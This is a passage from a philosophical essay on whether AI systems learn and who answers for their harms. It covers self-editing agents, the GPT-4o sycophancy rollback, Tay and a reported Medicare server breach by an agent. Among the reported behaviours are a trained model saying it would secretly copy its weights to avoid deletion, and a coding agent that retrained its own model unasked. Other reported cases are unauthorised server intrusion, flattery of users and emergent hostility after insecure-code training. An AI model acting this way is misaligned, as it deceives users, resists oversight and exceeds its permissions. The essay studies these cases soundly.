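The network has calculated what a learner would have predicted after changing its rule. This makes it more plausible that in-context learning is a kind of learning, but the network and the rule are both very simple, so the example does not show that a large language model handles ordinary prose in the same way.

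After reading "The nurse gave the patient a pill", a language model becomes more likely to use the same sentence structure again and less likely to write "gave a pill to the patient". *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains how researchers use this effect to look for learning from errors. If the model corrects its expectations, a structure that is surprising for a particular verb should have a larger effect than an expected one. Researchers have used such evidence to argue that in-context learning involves an update driven by error, but a fixed procedure could also give more weight to surprising text.

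#### The case that the rule stays the same

A sceptic can say that training has already given the model every rule it needs, and that it uses the examples only to choose among them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) reviews a theory of this kind, in which the model treats the examples as evidence about the task. Suppose the model initially gives "spell the word backwards" a 1% chance of being the task, and that under all the other tasks it knows, "tac" would follow "cat" one time in a thousand. After seeing "cat" followed by "tac" once, the model raises the probability of backwards spelling to about 91% without acquiring a new rule.

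Some of the mechanisms that language models use to adapt to their input may be quite simple. Researchers have found parts of these models, called induction heads, that look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it in the same way. A model that copies a pattern has responded to its input, but it has not revised the rule "continue the pattern".

One recent result seems to favour revision but turns out to be neutral. It treats the effect of the earlier text as an implicit change in the weights. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input *a* by its weights *W*, and the earlier text changes that input to *a* + *δ*. Then

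*W*(*a* + *δ*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The output is therefore exactly what the layer would have produced from the old input with different weights. But this equivalence holds for any change of input, whether or not anything has learned. If a calculator that doubles numbers receives 4 instead of 3, it gives 8 instead of 6. Multiplying the original 3 by 8/3 would also give 8, but nobody would say that the calculator had learned to multiply by 8/3. The implicit weight change also depends on *a*, so it differs for each new input and is not a single rule that the model has stored.

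#### What the dispute leaves open

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the network's weights as holding a general procedure and its temporary activity as holding what it has inferred about the present task. Both sides can accept this description. A person who works out from two examples that a ward lists surnames first also relies on an ability she already had. A larger fixed rule can describe any learner, so the model's use of a fixed procedure does not prove that it isn't learning.

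We learn more by resetting the text, as we did by resetting the beads in MENACE. The model stops spelling words backwards when we delete the examples, and another copy starts when we give it the same examples. The text therefore plays the role that *p* plays in other learners, at least while it is there.

What a model learns from examples in a conversation usually does not last, and the examples usually come from the user rather than from the results of the model's own actions. A conversation in which the model tries something, fails and does better after a complaint comes closer to the stricter definition. Even then, the model starts the next conversation without the lesson unless somebody carries it over.

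### Agents that save what they learn

An AI agent is typically a language model that a program runs repeatedly and connects to tools, so it can search files or execute code. The program can also save text from one task and add it to the model's input for the next. In-context learning can then carry over between tasks, which removes the main obstacle to counting it as adaptability.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent gains by learning from its earlier attempts. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and was given 109 tasks in four settings: fixing a software library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. It attempted each task 16 times before it could learn anything from that task, so its score depended on what it had learned from earlier tasks.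 It could learn only from the records of its own attempts and the feedback on them.

Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Keeping records of past attempts in its input raised its average success rate to 49.4% with the best of four methods. Adding reinforcement learning to train the weights raised it to 51.6%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with fixed weights.

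The agent looked fewer things up and finished faster, which suggests that it was partly remembering facts about its surroundings. Like the thermostat's record of last night's temperature, a remembered fact is not a new heuristic. But the agent also began to skip inspecting the current task and checking its own work, which was a change for the worse in its general way of working. Adding reinforcement learning helped restore the checks.

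These agents replayed complete records, but others write down lessons, strategies or reusable plans. A lesson can apply to more tasks than a record can. Some notes are narrow, such as one saying that a particular customer's database uses unusual dates, which helps only with that database. But a note to "run the tests before reporting success" applies even to software the agent has never seen. If the agent wrote that note because of an earlier failure and follows it in later tasks, it has revised a decision heuristic in the sense of Floridi's hospital case.

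A model's ability to revise its own heuristics still depends on things it did not choose. Its weights determine what lesson it draws and whether it follows that lesson. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, the researchers also decided which records to keep when space ran out, and existing tests determined what counted as success.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines a learning update as a change to an agent's weights or other saved state based on experience. An agent can meet this definition by changing only the other saved state, so a system with fixed weights can still learn.

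### The withdrawal of a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The episode is a useful test because both the fault and its correction began with people's reactions to the model.

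#### How approval produced flattery

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest response scores 8 on the main signal and 4 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest response, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering one wins by 14 to 12. The combination can have a bad result even when neither signal is perverse, since users have some reason to prefer an encouraging answer.

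Before release, most of OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff decided to release the model.

#### Who noticed and who decided

The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea, including destructive ones, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

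Late that night, its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A user could correct the flattery within one conversation by asking for blunter answers. ChatGPT's custom instructions could apply that request to the same user's later conversations, but not to anyone else's. Saved memory was not a reliable remedy either, because OpenAI found that it made the flattery worse in some cases, though it found no evidence that it did so in general.

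Sunday's change to the product altered only the model's input, and Monday's restored the weights from before the troublesome update. Restoring the weights returned the model to its earlier state without teaching it that flattery was wrong, much as MENACE would play its old game if someone put its old beads back.

The update is a better example of learning than the correction. Users' ratings of earlier responses helped produce lasting changes in how the model answered new questions, as the stricter definition requires. But OpenAI's staff chose which signals to use, how to weight them, and whether to release the result. Unlike MENACE's operator, they were not just following fixed instructions, so counting them as part of ChatGPT means attributing their decisions about the product to the product itself.

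For later models, the main change was in OpenAI's own procedures. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to consider users' long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release, and take testers' impressions more seriously. People at OpenAI, rather than the model, revised their general heuristics in response to the complaints.

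### From one model to its successor

The same distinction applies to a series of models. Each model a company releases may flatter users less than the last, but if each has fixed weights, the series changes as bacteria do when they become resistant to a drug, over generations rather than within an individual.

According to OpenAI, existing models write some of the ideal responses used in training, so an older model can pass on some of its habits to a newer one. The older model does not revise its own rules by doing this, just as a nurse who writes a training manual may influence every nurse who joins the hospital after her without changing how she works herself.

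The newer model benefits from how the older model's actions turned out only if the developer selects the training responses by their results. If a company kept the answers that had helped people and discarded those that had misled them, its line of models would learn from experience through the company's selection, while the older model's weights stayed the same.

### Systems that edit themselves

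Researchers have built systems in which a model does more of the work of revising the system's heuristics. These systems differ in what they can change and in what researchers still control.

#### Agents that edit their code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent. Its language model had fixed weights, but the agent could edit the surrounding code, including its tools and instructions. Each round worked as follows:

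1. The system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants.
2. A model examined the log of a task on which that agent had failed, and proposed a general improvement.
3. The agent edited its own code to make the improvement.
4. The researchers' program tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired general methods, such as replacing specific lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and making several attempts before choosing the best. Many of these improvements also worked with other language models.

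The edits changed the agents' heuristics, but it is less clear that the agents learned from their mistakes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed 145 of the edits. If the failed task shown to the system had guided the edit, the new agent should have been more likely to solve that task than the others its parent had failed. New agents solved the task shown 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

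A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. In a simulation, edits were no better than neutral on average, but the system kept building on the ones that happened to work. The median best score in the simulation was 51%, almost identical to the real system's.

The failures may still have been useful, because the system prompted for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would not show up in He's comparison. In a separate experiment, one small model repaired the failure it had seen 20 percentage points more often with relevant feedback than with feedback about a similar failure. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine may have improved more by selection than by understanding what went wrong. Ashby's homeostat also searched blindly, but it was a single machine that kept the connections that worked, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine kept successful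 versions in an archive and often left unsuccessful agents unchanged.

#### Agents that edit how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turned a failure into a proposed improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure part of the code that the agent could edit. They observe that adding a higher-level system to improve the procedure would only move the problem up a level, a point close to Hew's regress.

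The new agents scored 0.710 at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, up from 0 for the original agent, and 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated robot, up from 0.060. The first increase overstates how much prediction improved, because the original agent failed partly by giving answers in the wrong format.

A better test was whether the agents had learned anything about how to improve. The researchers applied the improvement procedure from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and held the procedure fixed. It produced agents that gained 0.620 within 50 rounds, whereas the original procedure produced almost no improvement. The agents had also begun to record their performance and write lessons in a lasting memory, including a warning that an earlier revision had overcorrected and made the agent accept far too many papers.

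These agents came closer to Hew's loop of rewriting than the systems he thought foreseeable in 2014. They could change how they sought a higher score, but the scoring method, the tasks and the language model's weights stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the method of choosing which agents to develop was also fixed.

Another agent, Live-SWE-Agent, makes smaller changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it alters its own tools during a software task rather than in a separate round of improvement.

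#### Models that change their weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, read a passage and wrote down some of its implications. A standard training procedure then used these implications to adjust the model's weights. The researchers then asked the model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

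The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own notes as well raised the figure to 39.7%. Reinforcement learning that favoured the kind of notes that led to better answers then raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

SEAL learned facts from the passages, and it also learned which kind of notes work best. The second is closer to acquiring a heuristic, because it applies to passages the model has not yet read. But as the model learned from further passages, it gradually did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

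According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), SEAL could choose its training data and some settings, but a fixed procedure used them to update its weights. The researchers also supplied the passages and the questions that determined its reward.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues removed the training procedure. They gave a 27-billion-weight model tools for reading and changing its own weights, along with its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write a program to make a change, test the edited version against the original, and then submit or withdraw the change.

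In the most successful session, the model became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. Many of its original answers had failed because it kept repeating itself until it ran out of space, and the edit made this less common. Because the edit changed a general habit, it could affect problems the model had never seen. In five of the first eight sessions of this kind, though, the model undid its changes. Smaller models from the same family either changed nothing or made themselves worse, including one whose score fell from 47.5% to zero.

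Each session started again from the original weights, so the model's edits did not accumulate from one session to the next. Fan and colleagues also set the task, the grading, the tools and the limits on what the model could edit.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code and tools | Language model, tests, choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | Its code and its way of improving it | Language model, tasks, scoring |
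| SEAL | Its weights, through notes it writes | Training procedure, tasks, reward |
| Fan and colleagues' model | Most of its weights directly | Task, grading, tools, limits |

Researchers set everything in the last column. In Sripada's terms, these systems can change their policies a great deal, and two of them can change how they learn, but none can reconsider the standard used to judge whether a change is an improvement.

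### What an update does to moral conduct

The self-editing experiments mostly measured whether a system solved more problems. They are poor evidence about its conduct, because learning can change behaviour that nobody was trying to change. A central question in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) is which of a model's other behaviours will change when it learns from one experience. A change in one belief could in principle alter how the model treats people, or make almost no difference.

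#### A new belief with limited effects

In a 2026 experiment, an experimenter trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 6,903 artificial documents that treated an invented report from 2027 as real. In the report, a respected group of researchers concluded that certain advanced language models were moral persons. After training, the model defended the report's conclusions in most tests of what it believed.

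The experimenter also asked the model 50 questions about an AI that had stolen a user's bitcoin and claimed it as payment for degrading work. The original model hardly ever sided with the AI, but the trained one did in 38% of its answers. Putting a summary of the report in the original model's input had an even larger effect than changing its weights.

In longer conversations about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the report concerned other models. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. It distinguished this from disabling a shutdown, which it called illegitimate.

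The belief strongly affected what the model said about moral status, but the model behaved much like the original in five workplace scenarios. These included a chance to interfere with its own shutdown, a request to delete another AI, and a choice of whether to give resources to a human or an AI.

The evidence is limited to one model and about five conversations per scenario, and another scenario was hard to interpret because the trained model invented tool results. The model also learned from documents rather than from the consequences of its own actions, so this was not adaptability in the stricter sense. Still, the result suggests that a model can acquire a new belief without acquiring a new decision heuristic. The model seemed to need a cue, such as the year 2027 or an explicit question about AI welfare, before the belief affected its answers.

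#### Narrow training with broad effects

In other cases, training on a narrow task has changed a model's behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the deceptive setting as well as from the code.

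The public goods games in *Pedagogical Games* had the opposite effect, broadly reducing harmful actions. The GPT-4o update changed more than the model's flattery. None of these changes required the model to reconsider whether its conduct was right.

The danger is greater when a system can start the training itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to train anything. It also reports that this kind of training could remove a model's learned refusals.

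In a more informative test of moral learning, researchers could give an agent with saved memory a justified complaint, such as that it had flattered someone about a poor essay. They would let it write its own lesson, then see how it responded to a reckless investment or a patient's plan to stop taking her medicine. If it had learned only to criticise essays, it would still encourage the patient to go ahead. If it became harsh with everyone, it would have learned a more general lesson without learning what was wrong with the flattery.

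## Who answers for what a learning machine does

OpenAI's staff answered for the flattering version of GPT-4o by explaining what had gone wrong, withdrawing the model and changing their procedures. It may seem less obvious that anyone should have to answer for harm done by a machine that keeps learning while people use it, because the machine can end up following rules that its makers never saw or tested.

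### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. Everyone knows roughly what a candle does, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. The user has control over a product because its operating manual, written or understood, describes what it will do.

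A machine that changes its own rules in use can depart from any manual. Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and injures a child as it gallops round the flat. His argument can be set out like this:

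1. Someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. Nobody else has enough control to be responsible either.
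5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thinks society cannot avoid the responsibility gap by refusing to use learning machines, because simpler machines could not run sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building or explore another planet. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

### How programmers lose control

Premise 2 rests on a history of programming techniques, each of which takes something away from the programmer.

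| Technique | What the programmer can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Nothing is lost: she can read and correct every line |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules | Easily follow the order in which the program applies its rules, though she can still read and correct them |
| Neural network | Read what the system has learned, so she has to test it with examples |
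| Reinforcement learning in use | Test a finished version, because the system keeps changing |
| Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection | Decide how the final program represents or solves the problem |
| Autonomous agent | Watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong |

Reinforcement learning requires the programmer to permit mistakes. A lift that uses it finds better ways of serving a building partly by trying worse ones, so its errors need not be faults in its construction.

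Only the fourth technique in the table necessarily involves learning after release. A neural network is just as hard to read when its weights are fixed, and an agent with fixed rules can act where nobody is watching. One of Matthias's own examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer, fits premise 2 badly for a similar reason. Its designers made it unlikely to miss a cancer, knowing that it would alarm healthy people more often, because they considered a missed cancer the worse mistake. If they are not to blame for a false alarm, that is because their choice was reasonable, not because they lost control of the machine.

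### Two questions about a learning machine

Matthias's argument is about people and leaves open whether learning makes the machine itself a moral agent. He writes that some of the machine's faulty behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself", but one can attribute a crash to a worn brake without thinking of the brake as a moral agent.

It is tempting to answer both questions at once, as if a machine could take on responsibility only by relieving its makers of it. But each answer to one question is compatible with each answer to the other, as four examples of learners show:

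| | The people behind the learner are not responsible | The people behind the learner are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The learner is a moral agent | A woman whose parents raised her well robs a bank | A woman whose parents taught her to rob banks robs one |
| The learner is not a moral agent | A gentle dog, whose owner keeps it on a lead, bites a child without warning | A dog bites a child after its owner trained it to attack |

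A learning machine could in principle belong in any of the four cells. The hospital robot that understands why pain matters might withhold a painkiller out of spite, even though its makers had done their best to prevent this, or it might do so because they had rewarded it for saving money on drugs. The programs that learned to keep the price of milk high are not moral agents on any ordinary view. Whether the shopkeepers are responsible depends on what they knew, or should have found out, about how such programs behave.

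A company cannot escape responsibility for what its machine does just by showing that the machine is a moral agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues made much the same point about designers. Finding a person who is to blame for what a machine did also doesn't show that the machine is not a moral agent.

### What a maker has to foresee

Premise 2 is plausible if it means that nobody can predict exactly what a learning machine will do, but responsibility seldom requires exact prediction. A man who fires a gun over a crowd doesn't know whether the bullet will hit anyone, but he is still responsible if it kills someone.

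Matthias's account of reinforcement learning makes it harder to excuse the maker. If errors are an unavoidable part of how a machine learns, its maker can foresee that it will make some. If each robot dog has a one in a thousand chance of injuring a child during a year, and the maker sells 50,000 of them, it should expect about fifty injuries a year. It can't know which children will be hurt, but it knows enough to ask whether the toy is worth selling and how to make it safer.

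Matthias dismisses statistical predictions of this kind because a statistic is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That is true, but a person can be responsible for taking a risk without a guarantee of the outcome. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for the risk he takes even though he has only a statistical idea of what might happen on the way home.

A maker can also control a machine that she cannot predict. An engineer could let the robot dog learn any gait but fit a motor that cannot drive it faster than a slow walk. She could let the lift experiment with where it waits but add a fixed rule that it must answer any call within five minutes. These limits would rule out the worst behaviour, even though she still could not predict the rest. The maker of a learning machine has more precautions to take, because she has to consider how it might come to behave as well as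 how it behaves when she sells it.

Matthias concedes in a note that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". It may be the point that matters most to the executive who missed her meeting. She wants someone to explain why she was stuck, and the manufacturer would be both explaining this and admitting fault if it said it had failed to disclose that the lift experiments on its passengers.

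#### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter. Tay was a chatbot designed to talk like a young American, and the company said it would learn from its conversations. Some users set out to make it offensive, and within a day it was posting racist messages and praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline.

Some of Tay's worst messages are poor examples of learning, because users had told it to repeat what they typed. But Microsoft had released a program that strangers could influence, and it knew that some of them would try to abuse it. In his apology, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, said his colleagues had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. He still took full responsibility on the company's behalf for not foreseeing it.

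Premise 2 does not seem to excuse Microsoft. If it did, Lee's apology would have been a mistake. It seems that Microsoft could not have predicted Tay's messages but could have predicted that people would try to teach Tay to be offensive, and should have protected it better. How much blame Microsoft deserves for this depends partly on what people knew in 2016. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes an earlier case in which a programmer released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he expected. Worms were then new enough for people to wonder whether he had been negligent, but today his surprise would not be a good excuse. A company that released an unprotected chatbot like Tay now would also have no excuse, because it could have learned from what happened to Tay.

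Tay also casts doubt on premise 4. Matthias writes that the maker of a learning machine transfers part of her control to the environment. Tay's environment included people who were trying to make it offensive. They had some control and knew what they were doing, so they were responsible too. Because many people can teach a learning machine, its learning may increase the number of people responsible for what it does.

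### The breach of the Medicare portal

A machine can act in surprising ways without learning after its release, as an incident in June 2026 showed. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine over the internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found that it could make the server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

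OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the company's delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

The model had not been released and may still have been in training. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says only that the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". If it was a training run, the result may have changed the model's weights, but normally only after the task was over. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent had to revise its rules to break in. Websites kept blocking it, so it tried other ways to get what it had been asked for, much as the simulated rescue vehicles changed their plans when they met a hazard.

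This persistence, and the skill to find a weakness in a server, came from the model's earlier training, as does nearly everything a language model does. If unpredictability excused OpenAI, it would also excuse the maker of any sufficiently capable agent, even one whose weights stayed fixed after training. Premise 2 is too narrow if the concern is unpredictability, because learning in use is only one cause of it.

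The breach fits the last technique Matthias describes, an agent that acts where its creator cannot see it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of the company's training and evaluation runs. But people had made the decisions that mattered. The agent had internet access without the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models, and the company did not monitor it closely enough to notice the break-in at the time. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government, a delay that the agent's unpredictability cannot explain, and did so in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

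OpenAI apologised, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. The legal answer could differ from the moral one. An offence may require someone to have intended the break-in. It is possible that nobody did, but that it was still careless to run the agent with so little supervision.

### Four kinds of gap

People who ask who was responsible for the Medicare breach may want to know who was at fault, why it happened, or who should have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias's gap is only one of four, each of which leaves a different question without a good answer.

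| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in a case like the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Every engineer took reasonable care, and nobody could have prevented the break-in |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The engineers cannot say why the agent chose to attack the server |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their actions to citizens | An agency cannot explain a failure because a private company has the information |
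| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to fulfil them | The researchers think only about whether the agent finds the data |

Learning can contribute to the first two gaps by making a system harder to predict and explain. It has much less to do with the other two, which depend on who holds information, how organisations work, and what engineers think their job is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies produce them when many people each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. This is known as the problem of many hands.

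They call Matthias's position "fatalism", because it treats the gap as new and insoluble. They contrast it with the "deflationism" of Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that AI will sometimes do harm for which nobody is to blame but deny that this is a special problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and we accept this if engineers made the risk as low as they could. Matthias also allows for blameless accidents. He says that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

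Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI, and until they settle that we cannot tell whether an accident was blameless. A company has less reason to be careful if it can always say that its system surprised everyone, and victims may find it harder to get compensation.

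They suggest designing for "meaningful human control", which means arranging both the technology and the people around it so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the people have the abilities their roles demand. They only sketch the idea, but it explains why the five-minute rule for the lift is a good precaution. Under that rule, the lift responds to the passengers' interest in not being stranded, whatever else it learns.

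### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. He argues that when AI does harm, many people are responsible, and the difficulty is deciding whom to ask.

Kiener has a particular kind of responsibility in mind. To be *answerable* for a harm is to be someone whom others can properly ask to explain and justify what she did. He proposes that two conditions are enough to make a person answerable:

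1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires her to have been at fault or to have foreseen the particular harm. Kiener's main example, which he takes from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

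Kiener's reason is that an obligation does not vanish when someone fails to achieve its aim. A father who promised to take his children to the beach today but could not should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. A driver who was supposed to avoid hitting people but hit someone should likewise do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the victim's family.

Suppose Carol writes software for a self-driving car. The software speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. On Kiener's account, both Carol and Dan are answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and managers who contributed to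 the crash and had a duty to guard against such accidents.

A person is no less answerable for a harm because others share responsibility for it. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". For the same reason, a learning machine could be a moral agent without reducing its makers' responsibility.

Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. We cannot realistically demand answers from everyone who contributed, but picking out a few seems arbitrary and unfair. The second problem is less serious than it looks. Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have stronger obligations to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. In the Medicare case, it was not arbitrary for the Australian prime minister to call the head of OpenAI instead of an engineer who had worked on one part of the model. Kiener adds that someone can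 also volunteer to answer, as Lee did for Microsoft, so that nobody is unfairly singled out.

Matthias could reply that being answerable is not the same as being to blame. If Carol and Dan were both as careful as the lorry driver, two people can explain the crash but nobody deserves blame for it, which is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean by a culpability gap. Kiener answers that there is a gap only if blame is missing and we need it. If people explain themselves honestly, and investigators can still blame anyone who turns out to have been careless, it isn't clear what purpose further blame would serve.

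That seems right for real accidents, such as lightning strikes, where nobody needs to be blamed. It is less convincing when a company repeatedly releases systems it doesn't understand. The company is to blame for continuing to take the same risk, even if each accident might look blameless on its own.

### How European law treats learning

Lawmakers have had to make rules for learning machines while philosophers still disagree about them. Two recent European Union laws explicitly mention learning, and both place the resulting duties or liabilities on people and companies.

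The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness, according to the Act's introductory text, is an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes this ability an optional feature of the product, so a language model with fixed weights can fall under the Act just as easily as one that keeps learning. Floridi and Sanders, by contrast, make adaptability a condition of being an agent.

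The Act then adds duties for high-risk systems that do keep learning. One requires developers to design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which emergency patients a doctor should examine first. If the program wrongly gives low priority to patients who speak poor English, doctors will examine them later and less thoroughly, and record fewer serious illnesses among them. The program will learn from these records that such patients are rarely very ill.

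The Act also normally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. But if the system keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider has to say what kinds of change to expect, but does not have to predict every new setting. If the system changes in an unplanned way that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements, the earlier assessment no longer covers it. Premise 2 overlooks a similar distinction, between foreseeing that a machine will change within certain limits and foreseeing exactly how.

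The Product Liability Directive of 2024 concerns compensation. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they have to consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The directive's introductory text states more directly that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

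Under these rules, the maker of Matthias's robot dog could not escape a claim from the injured child's family just by pointing out that the robot had taught itself to gallop. In most EU countries, the maker could still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. But the relevant defect may be that the robot was free to learn dangerous ways of moving, and engineers could have discovered that before the robot went on sale.

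Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury or certain damage to their property or data, so the executive who missed her meeting would probably get nothing from the lift's manufacturer. The directive would not have helped the Australian government either, even if the breach had happened in Europe, because a government is not an individual and the agent read statistics without injuring anyone.

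Neither law makes the machine itself answerable, although in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Liability without fault doesn't imply that the manufacturer did anything morally wrong. A court can order a company to compensate a child without deciding whether its engineers deserve blame or whether the robot is a moral agent.
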